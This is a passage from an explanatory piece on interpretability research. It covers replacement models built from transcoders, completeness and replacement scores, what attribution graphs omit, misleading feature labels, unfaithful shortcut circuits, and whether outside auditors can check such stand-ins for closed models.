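Suppose a token activates feature A, A activates feature B, and B produces the output. If 20% of the input at each of the three steps comes from an error, completeness is 0.8. But only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the output's influence traces back to the prompt, so the replacement score is 0.51. The replacement score is more useful for a reader who wants the whole route from prompt to output.

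*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reported a completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617 for its new way of choosing active features, compared with 0.894 and 0.577 for a cross-layer transcoder that chooses them layer by layer. A replacement score of 0.617 means that 38% of the influence still involves errors. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training transcoders, reported completeness and replacement scores of about 0.95 and 0.8 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The studies used different models and prompts, so *CLT-Forge*'s higher scores don't show that its method is better.

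### What a diagram leaves out

Graphs can reveal real structure in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features tracks the approximate size of the sum and another tracks its last digit, and together they produce 95. Researchers tested this by suppressing features inside the original model. Without the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. This is good evidence that the model keeps the two calculations partly separate. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the graph didn't predict every detail.

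Ameisen and colleagues are frank about what their graphs omit:

- They don't explain attention. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the right option, but not how it picked out 1945.
- They can't explain the errors. When someone asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.
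- They show only active features. Features that stand for "can't answer" go quiet when a question is about someone well known, and a graph of active features gives no sign of this.

The diagrams that most readers see omit still more. By default, the researchers cut about nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand and draw the part of the graph they find most interesting, calling the results "simplified stories". They deliberately don't measure how much of the output these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts such as "this is a math problem".

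The labels on features can mislead too. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that respond to green things and promote green-related words. Both were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass, but only one of them changed the answer, from green to red, when suppressed. The other mattered when the question was about the code for green on a web page. They also gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank them by how likely they were to affect an answer. With the usual descriptions, the correct feature's average rank was 0.446, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. Adding information about which later features each one connects to improved this to 0.355. The test was small, but it suggests that the usual labels give little information about what a feature does.

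### The right output by the wrong steps

Even if the replacement model had no errors and its labels were perfect, it could still reach its outputs differently from the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which can put a list in the same order by different methods. He trained transcoders to imitate a model that turns every number in a list into its absolute value. When one list made up 5% of the training examples, the transcoder developed a feature just for that list. It had memorized the list, which the original treats like any other.

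*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that the cross-layer design also lets a transcoder turn a calculation with several steps into a set of one-step shortcuts. In the loan example, a model might combine debts and income into a measure of financial strain and then refuse people with too much strain. The transcoder's graph could leave out the strain measure and show debts and income leading directly to refusal.

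The training penalty in *Circuit Tracing* encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the overall length of a feature's output weights across all layers. If one feature contributes with strength 1 to each of $N$ layers, that length is $\sqrt{N}$, whereas $N$ separate features would have a combined length of $N$. For four layers, the lengths are 2 and 4. The penalty therefore favours one early feature that does everything over a chain of features that follows the original model's steps. The strongest evidence comes from a toy model whose true steps the researchers knew. In real language models, they found that cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different explanations of the same behaviour, but either could be wrong because nobody knows the true steps.

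In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared how single-layer transcoders and the original MLPs in real models respond to tiny changes in their input, on a scale where 1 means the responses have the same pattern. In one open model, Gemma 3 4B, the score was about 0.3. Nearly all of that came from features that closely copy an individual neuron, and the remaining features scored only about 0.05 on their own. Olah argues that even a good transcoder shouldn't score 1, because the original MLP's responses include side effects of packing many concepts into few neurons. But 0.05 is so low that it is hard to see the remaining features as a description of what the MLP does.

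Many of the features also depended on chance, which is a reason to be suspicious of them as a summary of the model. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, only about 22,000 of the million features in one had a close match in the other.

Their alternative is to keep only the original's most active neurons, about 50 per token, and train a simple correction to their combined output. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse than transcoders on every measure. With the correction, however, the neurons matched the original's output probabilities more closely than transcoders did, though they reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Transcoders were better at detecting very specific things, such as a particular two-word phrase. The study covers models of up to 27 billion parameters and includes little on cross-layer transcoders,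 so it doesn't settle which method would work best on the largest models.

### Who can check a stand-in

The two kinds of stand-in differ from a rule summary in what researchers measure and in what a reader gets to see:

| | Rule summary | Open model in place of a closed one | Replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers measure | Mostly agreement on outputs | Agreement on answers and on the effect of removing text | Agreement on the next token, the role of errors, and the effect of suppressing features |
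| What the reader sees | Every rule, but often not where the rules fail | The whole open model, but nothing inside the closed one | Usually a hand-picked part of a graph for one prompt |
| Who can check it | Anyone who can submit inputs to the model | Anyone who can see the closed model's probabilities | Anyone who has the original's parameters and the transcoder |

Researchers have tested replacement models more thoroughly than most rule summaries, because suppressing a feature in the original model tests internal fidelity directly. Across many pairs of features, the influence of one feature on another shown in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of suppressing the first feature. Agreement is much worse across many layers, because small discrepancies build up at each one.

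For a closed model, however, only the company can run these tests. Readers can explore Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku interactively, but can't suppress a feature to see what happens. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced Anthropic's release of software that lets anyone make such graphs for popular open models. It says the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

An outside auditor might combine the two approaches by tracing a behaviour in an open model and using the resulting graph to explain a closed one. That explanation could fail because the graph doesn't match the open model, or because the open model doesn't work like the closed one. The auditor can test for the first problem by suppressing features in the open model. To test for the second, she would have to derive a prediction from the graph, such as that deleting a certain sentence from the prompt will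 reverse the answer, and check it on the closed model. A correct prediction would show that the closed model depends on the same sentence, though it might use it differently.
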